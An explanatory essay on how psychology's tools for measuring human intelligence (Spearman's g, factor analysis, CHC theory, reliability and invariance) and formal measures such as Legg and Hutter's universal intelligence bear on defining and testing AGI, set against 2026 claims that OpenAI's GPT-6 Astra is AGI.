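# What cognitive science, neuroscience and psychology can contribute to defining and measuring general intelligence in AI

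## How general intelligence is measured in people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the range of mental abilities that people have, and there is no agreed test for it. Psychologists have measured intelligence in people for more than a century and have developed statistical methods, a classification of human abilities, and standards for judging whether a test measures what it should. Some researchers want to use these tools on AI. Others reply that tools made for humans give misleading results when applied to machines. Judging between these views requires knowing how the tools work in people, which is less obvious than everyday talk of IQ suggests.

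The lack of a test became a practical matter on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not say which definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, linked the announcement to Astra's launch. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted it as his second such announcement of the year.

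A week after the launch, the AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. In Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had also just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized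 and verified it. The society sensibly kept the two models separate, since abilities spread across several systems should not be credited to one.

Astra's available scores varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of very difficult mathematics, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools. ARC Prize, the foundation behind those games, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, went further, saying that nobody could make that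 judgement because there was "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to make it against. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that there would ever be a single test.

### Spearman's finding

Around 1900, psychologists faced a version of this question about schoolchildren. They wanted to know whether a child's marks in Latin and arithmetic, a teacher's opinion of how bright the child was, and perhaps a laboratory score reflected one ability, several, or nothing in particular. Researchers then usually decided in advance what "attention" or "imagination" was and looked for its effects. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) instead started by measuring many performances, then computed how closely each pair agreed, and left explaining the agreement for later.

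The measure of agreement was the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who stand above the average on one measure tend to stand above it on the other, and zero when the two show no such tendency either way. At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman had examination marks in four subjects, a ranking of musical talent, and a test in which each boy had to tell apart two nearly identical tones. The two musical measures correlated with the school subjects like this:

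| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Performance in classics (Greek and Latin) had a correlation of 0.66 with the ability to tell tones apart, though the two have no obvious connection. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with the tone test (0.40). The four school subjects ranked in the same order by strength of correlation, apart from one tie, whichever measure Spearman compared them with. He called this regularity a hierarchy.

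Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, so someone who does better than average on one tends to do better on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Researchers have found it across populations and very different sets of tests. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* gives a modern example from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, in which scores for mathematics, reading, science and problem-solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

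Spearman drew a much stronger conclusion from thin evidence. Every measurement contains error, and random error lowers correlations. To correct for this, Spearman divided the correlation between two sets of measures by the square root of the product of the correlations within each set. At a village school, three sensory tests correlated 0.38 on average with ratings of the children's intelligence. The ratings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests 0.25. The corrected figure is 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. Spearman averaged it with other estimates, got 1.00, and concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was the same thing as what the ratings had in common.

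But no true correlation can exceed 1, and a correction that nearly triples a figure from two dozen children also magnifies chance error. The study's three groups had 24, 23 and 27 members, according to *The Theory of General Ability*, a textbook chapter by William Brown and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman also found an exception in his own data. The element common to two Latin exercises coincided with the element common to two French ones only to the extent of 0.86, because each language had something of its own. He treated this as a detail that appears when tasks closely resemble each other, but later researchers gave it much more importance.

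### Factor analysis, with a worked example

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining many correlations by a few unobserved variables. In the simplest case there is a single one, the general factor, which psychologists write as g when it comes from people's test scores. The model splits each score into two parts:

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

The specific part covers skills that only this test needs, plus measurement error. The loading is how strongly the test reflects g. If scores are standardized, it equals the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

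Suppose that matrix puzzles (find the figure that completes a pattern) have a loading of 0.9, a vocabulary test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. Then the correlations are:

- puzzles and vocabulary: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- puzzles and memory: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- vocabulary and memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers observe only the correlations and must calculate the loadings from them. For the puzzles, they multiply the two correlations that involve the puzzles and divide by the one that does not, which gives (0.63 × 0.54) / 0.42 = 0.81. The other two loadings cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of the puzzles' loading, which is therefore 0.9. The same steps give squared loadings of 0.49 for vocabulary and 0.36 for memory. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (its spread across people) that the factor explains. The average of the three is 0.55, so g explains about 55% of the variance in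 this small battery. The other 45% comes from specific skills and error.

Three tests, however, provide little evidence for a single factor. A one-factor model has three loadings to estimate from three correlations, so it fits most sets of positive correlations perfectly, whatever produced them. With a fourth test, the model can fail to fit. If a single factor is enough, a verbal reasoning test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations within the pairs gives the same product each time: 0.63 × 0.30, 0.54 × 0.35 and 0.45 × 0.42 all equal 0.189. Spearman used equalities of this kind to check for a single factor (the differences between such products are called "tetrads"). If vocabulary and verbal reasoning also draw on a shared verbal ability, and so correlate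 at 0.50 instead of 0.35, one product rises to 0.27, and the battery needs a second, narrower factor to explain the difference.

Real correlations never fit exactly, so software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60% as the typical share for the first component in human test batteries. The two methods give different percentages even on the same data. For the three tests above, the first component accounts for about 69% of the variance and the factor for 55%, because the weighted sum also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Comparing percentages across studies therefore requires knowing which method and which tests produced each one.

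### A description of differences

Factor analysis starts from correlations between test scores, and a correlation exists only across a group. If everyone in the sample scored twenty points higher on every test, the correlations, the loadings and the share of variance explained by g would stay the same. If everyone in a population had the same high level of every ability, their scores would differ only by error. The tests would then not correlate with one another, and factor analysis would find no g.

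The g factor describes how people differ from one another, so it cannot be measured by examining one person in isolation. Psychologists compute an individual's score as a weighted sum of that person's standings on several tests relative to a reference sample. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average of that sample. IQ points are not units of an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as someone with an IQ of 70.

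People who ask whether an AI system is general usually want to know about its breadth, meaning whether it can do most of what people can do. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. Much discussion of AGI overlooks this difference. The superb population described above has breadth but no general factor (g). A population of children who can do only five simple tasks, where each child does either all five well or all five badly, has a strong g but hardly any breadth. A single system such as Astra, with one score on each of a dozen benchmarks, provides no correlations between abilities, so its results contain no g.

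### Why the scores correlate

The general factor summarizes the positive manifold, but psychologists have argued for more than a hundred years over whether it also explains the manifold. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from "psychological g", a single capacity or cause in people that makes the tests correlate.

Brown and Thomson's chapter identifies a logical gap in Spearman's argument. Spearman was right that a general factor would produce a hierarchy among the correlations, but he then took the hierarchy as proof of a general factor. That does not follow if something else would also produce the hierarchy, and Thomson had found such an alternative, first in experiments with dice and later in algebra.

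He pictured the mind as a large stock of small independent elements, or "bonds": inherited traits, bits of information, practised skills, habits of thought. People differ on each one separately. A test draws on a random share of the stock, and the score is the sum of the bonds it happens to draw on. Say there are 1,000 bonds, that matrix puzzles draw on 81% of them, vocabulary on 49% and memory on 36%. Chance alone will put about 397 bonds in both the puzzles and the vocabulary test, since 81% of 490 is 397. Those common bonds are the only reason for the two scores to agree, and the correlation is the overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

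397 / √(810 × 490) = 0.63

In general, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For the other pairs, this gives √(0.81 × 0.36) = 0.54 and √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42. These are the same three correlations as before, so factor analysis would return the same three loadings and the same 55%, even though no single ability underlies all the scores. Only about 143 of the 1,000 bonds contribute to all three tests. If ten tests each drew on half the bonds, about one bond in a thousand would contribute to all ten.

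Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman against this. Tredoux argues that any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the shares Thomson assigns to the tests are loadings under another name. The algebra is hard to deny, since a share of 81% is the square of a loading of 0.9. But Tredoux concedes a good deal here, because most people who hear that intelligence is one thing don't picture a pool of a thousand unrelated elements. Tredoux also objects to the mechanism. The steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so something must put them in order, and adding more bonds would not do that. This counts against the bonds as a literal account of thinking, which Thomson invited others to imagine but never committed himself to.

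Two more recent theories also explain the correlations between abilities without a general cause. One is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and then help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, reading supplies knowledge, and knowledge makes it easier to reason about new material. If each of two abilities settles at a limit of its own plus 0.3 times the level of the other, and the limits are uncorrelated across people and equally variable, the two abilities will correlate at (2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. On this theory, correlations should strengthen as abilities develop, so data on young children could in principle distinguish mutualism from a cause that is present from the start.

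Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's view but drops the idea that tests sample mental processes at random. Some processes serve only one kind of task, such as mentally rotating a shape. Others, especially attention control and the ability to hold several things in mind at once, serve nearly all tasks. Test scores correlate because so many tests need these executive processes. The processes also act as a bottleneck, so a person who loses track halfway through a verbal puzzle will fail it however many words they know. In this theory, g is an index that summarizes the overlapping processes but does not cause them.

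Krakauer collects the main evidence for g as a real cause. The positive manifold recurs across cultures and test batteries. General factors from batteries that different people built for different purposes correlate above 0.95 with each other. Researchers have reported a general factor in mice. Scores on g also correlate with health and with success at work and in education. Those who believe in a single cause have suggested that it is "mental energy", processing speed, or a particular brain network.

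The agreement between batteries is the most impressive finding on the list, and it rules out the idea that g is an accident of one choice of tests. It is weaker evidence on whether g has one cause or many. Thomson's formula applies equally to tests from the same battery and from different ones, so general factors from different batteries should coincide on his model too. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the bonds model as a serious competitor to the g model. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concluded that the two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of the brain. Choosing between them probably requires evidence other than correlations between tests, such as studies of development or of the brain. A general factor extracted from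 the scores of AI models will be ambiguous in the same way.

### The map of human abilities

Meanwhile, psychologists kept finding that one factor was not enough. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization, associative memory and reasoning. His findings and Spearman's can both be right if a score depends on a general factor, a narrower group factor and something specific to the test. The Latin and French exercises had already suggested this, but for a time Thurstone's results seemed to refute Spearman.

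Raymond Cattell and John Horn divided intelligence into fluid and crystallized forms, the distinction that matters most for AI. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems where prior knowledge is little help, and matrix puzzles are the standard test of it. Crystallized intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and skill, as in a vocabulary test. In people the two correlate strongly, but fluid ability peaks earlier in life. Kyllonen reports that the general factor is identical or nearly identical to fluid ability, which overlaps heavily with working memory and the control of attention.

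In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of 460 datasets from almost a century of research and arranged the results in three layers. Psychologists later merged his scheme with Horn and Cattell's into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which puts g at the top, eight to ten broad abilities below it, and about 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the base. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, visual and auditory processing, speed, and, in some versions, quantitative knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards this design since the late 1990s.

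That gives CHC theory a strong claim to be the standard account of human abilities, but it does not make the theory correct in every detail. Kyllonen reviews criticisms that the theory lists many abilities, some with little justification, and relies on one commercial test battery, the Woodcock-Johnson. It also groups retrieving facts with producing new ideas, which look like different abilities. A rival scheme with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities has fitted some datasets slightly better. Even Wendy Johnson, who helped develop the rival scheme, doubts that either has found the real divisions between abilities. She points out that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", so an ability that nobody has written a test for cannot show up as a factor.

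A more practical criticism is that the differences between a person's scores on separate abilities, such as memory and spatial ability, can be mostly noise. Teachers and school psychologists like cognitive profiles, which report these scores separately, because they seem to show where a person is strong or weak. But by Kyllonen's figures, the general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the variance in any one test score, and much of the rest may be error. A profile is worth reporting only if each score in it rests on enough good measurements to be reliable by itself.

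### Reliability, validity and invariance

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent results, such as ranking the same people in the same order if they sat an equivalent version a week later. Spearman compared examination papers at the preparatory school and found that two papers in the same subject correlated at 0.86 on average. Whole examinations correlated at 0.95, since a bad question or a bad morning matters less in a longer test. Spearman estimated that a child's "common sense" reflected general intelligence much more strongly than mathematics did, but a child's rank in the arithmetic class was a better guide to general intelligence because people's impressions of how bright a child was contained much more error.

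A perfectly consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Clark Wissler had found almost no relation between Columbia University students' grades and their scores on laboratory tests, which seemed to contradict Spearman's results. Spearman replied that so many other things affected scores on Columbia's tone test that Wissler himself preferred to call it a test of memory. No single number establishes construct validity, so researchers build a case from several kinds of evidence. Scores should correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones, and they should respond to changes in the task as expected from a theory of the ability. The case for validity fails if people can get the right answers without using that ability.

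A test has measurement invariance across two populations if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both, so that two people of equal ability have the same expected score whichever population they come from. For example, if two groups of children are equally good at arithmetic, but one group speaks English natively and the other is still learning it, the learners will score lower on arithmetic problems written in English. The test may still reliably rank the children within each group by arithmetic ability, but comparing the groups would wrongly suggest that the learners are worse at arithmetic. Examining each group's scores separately may not reveal this bias.

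## Arguments for and against using the human mind as the standard

An arithmetic test in English can give misleading results for children who are still learning English, and a test written for people could be far more misleading for a machine. Researchers disagree on whether to adapt psychology's tools to AI or abandon them, and they often conflate three proposals. One is to copy the mechanisms of human thought. Another is to test machines for each human ability, such as reasoning and memory. The most modest is to borrow only psychology's methods, such as reliability checks and factor analysis, and apply them to whatever tasks suit machines.

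The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) makes a distinction that helps to separate these proposals. It describes information-processing systems at three levels: what a system computes and why, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, an electronic till and a shopkeeper with a pencil compute the same sum of prices in different ways. The shopkeeper adds decimal digits from right to left and carries the ones, while the till adds binary numbers in its circuits.

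Copying the mind's mechanisms requires a machine to use the same steps as people, and perhaps similar hardware, while copying the list of human abilities only requires it to match what people can compute. Borrowing psychology's statistical methods requires no similarity, since factor analysis works on any table of scores. But a list of abilities still brings in some assumptions about mechanisms. Psychologists treat a matrix puzzle as a test of reasoning because they assume that people work the answer out. If a machine finds the answer by other steps, its score may not indicate the same ability.

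### The only agreed example

The simplest argument for using the human mind as the standard is that people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. This shows that the human mixture of abilities is enough for general intelligence, but with only one example, nobody can tell which features general intelligence requires and which are peculiar to people. The AI researcher Pei Wang has argued that researchers should therefore say where they want their systems to resemble the human mind and why the resemblance would help.

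A second argument for the human standard is that psychology has defined "general" carefully, whereas AI companies use the word loosely. But psychology's definition describes how people's scores on different tests correlate, not how broad a person's or system's abilities are. Psychology's classification of abilities is more useful for describing breadth.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes a more detailed argument, focused on mechanisms. It lists ingredients of human learning that the neural networks of the time mostly lacked. Infants already know that objects are solid and continue to exist when out of sight, and that other people have goals. People learn by building causal models to explain what they see. They assemble new concepts from familiar parts, and they learn new tasks faster by drawing on earlier ones.

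Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play but scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. An improved version reached 96%, but learning was still slow. After two hours, one variant was below 3.5% of the gamer's score, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched a two-minute video of expert play and matched or beat the gamer's average within 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

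A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the network started from nothing and the human had years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines needed this prior knowledge. Their reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for copying human mechanisms, because a machine might get its prior knowledge in another way. Language models get much of theirs from text, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest how far AI has come since DQN. Lake and colleagues left open whether children are born with the early ingredients or learn them. They also called AI that ignores human cognition "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach". Their list is probably more useful now as a set of things to test for than as a plan for building AI.

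### What g can offer

*Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) examines whether copying the mind's mechanisms would mean building a machine around g. It distinguishes projects that emulate human intelligence, by producing similar behaviour by any means, from projects that simulate it, by also reproducing the underlying processes.

Serpico and Frixione think g is a risky guide for simulating the human mind. Researchers have linked IQ to processing speed, working memory, brain size and much else, but many of these links are weak or fail to replicate. Mutualism and similar theories explain the positive correlations among cognitive tests (the positive manifold) without any single mechanism. An engineer who gave a machine a central, general-purpose module on the grounds that people have g would therefore be relying on a disputed theory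 of the human mind. Serpico and Frixione direct this warning at Wang, whose reasoning system NARS uses a domain-general core to coordinate specialized programs. The warning seems fair, though such a core could still work well for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

They are more open to using g when the goal is emulation, and suggest that g, as IQ tests assess it, could help to evaluate a machine's behaviour. But they also describe statistical g as a property of a population, which implies that a single machine has no g to assess. An emulation project can use the same tests and report the machine's score on each part, but the total would not mean what an IQ means.

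### Bodies, evolution and schooling

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for their survival, which is a reason not to use the human mind as the standard. Walking feels easier than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. So how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it requires. A list of human abilities would also leave out navigating by echoes, which some animals do far better than any person could.

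Schooling and human limits also affect what the tests measure. A vocabulary test is informative about people partly because faster learners pick up more words from similar experience, but a model trained on a vast amount of text has had very different experience. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that the memory and arithmetic tasks in some intelligence tests are trivial for a computer. Skill at arithmetic indicates other abilities in people because the two correlate, but a pocket calculator has that skill without the other abilities. The correlations that g summarizes come from human test scores, and machines need not share them.

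Legg and Hutter also reject IQ as a scale for machines because it measures a person's standing in a group, and the group of existing machines changes whenever technology advances. The usual way of checking a test is also hard to apply beyond humans. Alfred Binet's 1905 test predicted how well children would do at school, but it is unclear what a test for animals should predict. Legg and Hutter note that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

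How much these objections matter depends on what the standard is for. Judging whether AI could do most human work requires a list of human abilities, including those that exist only because of how people evolved. Comparing a person, a rat and a program on one scale requires a different standard, as does looking for abilities that machines have and people lack.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

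In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied that human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying on a podcast that people's sense of themselves as general is "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves. LeCun had held this view since at least 2020, when *Human ≠ AGI* quoted him saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he gave this view as Meta's reason for avoiding the term AGI.

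Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he argued that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealized computers that can run any program), so in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said it is remarkable that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess at all.

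LeCun's side answered at greater length in February 2026, in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which LeCun co-authored. They wrote that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". For example, a rule that turns ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output must cover 1,024 combinations of inputs, so there are 2^1,024 such rules, or about 10^308. With 100 inputs, just writing down a typical rule would take about 10^30 bits, so no brain or computer could learn most of these rules.

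Both arguments are largely correct, but neither supplies a usable standard. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, so it is general in Hassabis's theoretical sense even with no software installed. His condition of "enough time, memory and data" also sets aside the limits that make some learners better than others. LeCun's demand would rule out every finite system. His chess example gives him little support, because playing worse than a computer shows a low level of skill in one activity and is little evidence of how many activities people can learn. A workable test has to specify a range of tasks and limits on time and data, then measure how much of the range a system can master within those limits.

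Goldfeder and colleagues go partway towards this. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in human abilities. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But the first half of the definition still relies on a list of human activities, and somebody must decide which are important.

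### A measure without people

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to remove people from the definition altogether. They collected definitions of intelligence from experts and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with observations and a reward, which is a number saying how well the agent is doing. The reward lets the tester set a goal without using language, much as a trainer uses food with a dog. Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formula:

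Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which the definition caps at 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and this weighting gives higher scores to agents that expect simple patterns. A person who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 also expects a simple pattern, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

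To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. A chess specialist plays perfectly but can do nothing else. A simple learner remembers its last two moves and notices which ones worked.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a biased coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
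| Alternate two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275, about 280 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learning program above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which matches the intuition that Deep Blue was powerful but narrow.

Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter candidates, some of which never stop, and no general method can identify those in advance. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any substitute has to estimate the sum from a sample of environments.

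The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on which dishes the cook already knows. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits, the coin game 10 and the button game 11. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.001, so their ranking would reverse though neither had changed. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that the number is small for reasonable machines. But every bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 8 bits changes it by a factor of 256. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) summarizes the most damaging result, that a suitable choice of machine can make any program count as optimal. The result comes from *Bad Universal Priors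 and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote. Deciding which machines are reasonable can therefore bring human preferences back into the measure.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Environments that a short program can describe need not be the ones that matter to anybody. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs, since human brains are largely specialized for processing sensory information.

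The "No Free Lunch" theorem, however, is not a sound objection to definitions of intelligence that claim true generality, though it is a common one. Under the theorem, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that such definitions conflict with this result, but Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally. Nor is a scale defective just because finite systems cannot reach the top of it.

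### Adaptation with limited resources

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores the resources an agent uses. Philosophers have imagined a machine that answers every question from a gigantic table prepared in advance, and many people hesitate to call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it succeeds. By contrast, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) records Wang's view that intelligence is the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". The giant table fails Wang's definition because it never has to adapt. François Chollet's similar definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, underlies the ARC tests.

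Building on Wang's idea, Michael Timothy Bennett objects that most formal definitions treat intelligence as a property of software alone, although success also depends on the hardware and the surroundings, including the people who judge the result. Changing either can turn success into failure while the software stays the same. AI evaluators saw this with Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. Bennett therefore compares whole systems by the tasks they can complete. He considers system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more.

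This avoids choosing weights, but it often gives no answer. A person and a language model can each do things the other cannot, so neither ranks above the other. Ranking them overall would again require deciding which tasks count for more. Bennett also sets the threshold for AGI at adapting at least as generally as a human scientist, which makes humans the standard again.

He has another reason to doubt the emphasis on simplicity. In experiments with binary arithmetic, programs that chose the least restrictive rule consistent with the examples generalized 110 to 500% better than programs that chose the simplest one. These were small, artificial problems, so the results don't establish which principle works better elsewhere.

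### Psychology's methods for any system

José Hernández-Orallo started from psychology's methods and tried to free them from human norms. In the late 1990s he and colleagues devised the C-Test, which looks like part of an IQ test. One item asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j (m). A harder one asks for the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ (g, because two sequences alternate). In an ordinary test, an item is difficult if many people get it wrong. The C-Test instead bases difficulty on the complexity of each pattern, calculated by a formula that includes running time so that the result is computable. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on it were intuitively reasonable, and call it the only formal definition they knew of that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism is that test-takers only predict sequences and never act on anything.

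In 2014, Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda proposed a wider programme called universal psychometrics. It would measure the abilities of any system that interacts with its surroundings, including people, animals, programs and combinations of these. It would derive a task's difficulty from the task itself instead of from how a human population performs on it. Testers could change how they present a task, for example by using rewards for an animal and written instructions for a human adult, but would have to keep the underlying problem the same.

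A test that removes every human advantage for the sake of fairness may also remove much of what its users meant by intelligence. In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple learning program in the same set of abstract environments, inspired by Legg and Hutter's measure. They did about equally well, but few would conclude that the program was as intelligent as the people. The environments probably gave people little chance to use what they know or to learn from one another.

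In a 2024 paper in *Intelligence*, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai defined intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully, through perception and thought in people and through computation in machines. The goals must be novel because a student who has practised the exact questions shows achievement rather than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that most AI results at the time showed achievement or expertise for the same reason. They called for a discipline of "AI metrics" with psychology's standards of reliability and validity. This is the most defensible kind of borrowing from psychology because it doesn't require machines to think like people, but testers do need to know what was in a model's training data, which companies seldom disclose in full. Gignac and Szodorai also describe AGI as the variance shared across AI systems' performances.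 That makes it a property of a population of systems, so OpenAI could not use this description to decide whether Astra qualifies.

### Whether current AI already qualifies

In 2026, people still reach opposite verdicts on the same systems. In a commentary in *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that "by reasonable standards" machines already have general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. He treats level of ability and generality as separate dimensions, so a calculator is superhuman but narrow. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it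 can go on to an unlimited range of tasks. Musser adds that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the way human abilities divide is a poor guide to how a language model's abilities are organized.

Those who disagree mostly appeal to learning or originality. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun borrows a saying attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a field, used Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself,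 though faster. This is one user's impression of one model, and the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's stronger internal model counts against extending it to AI in general.

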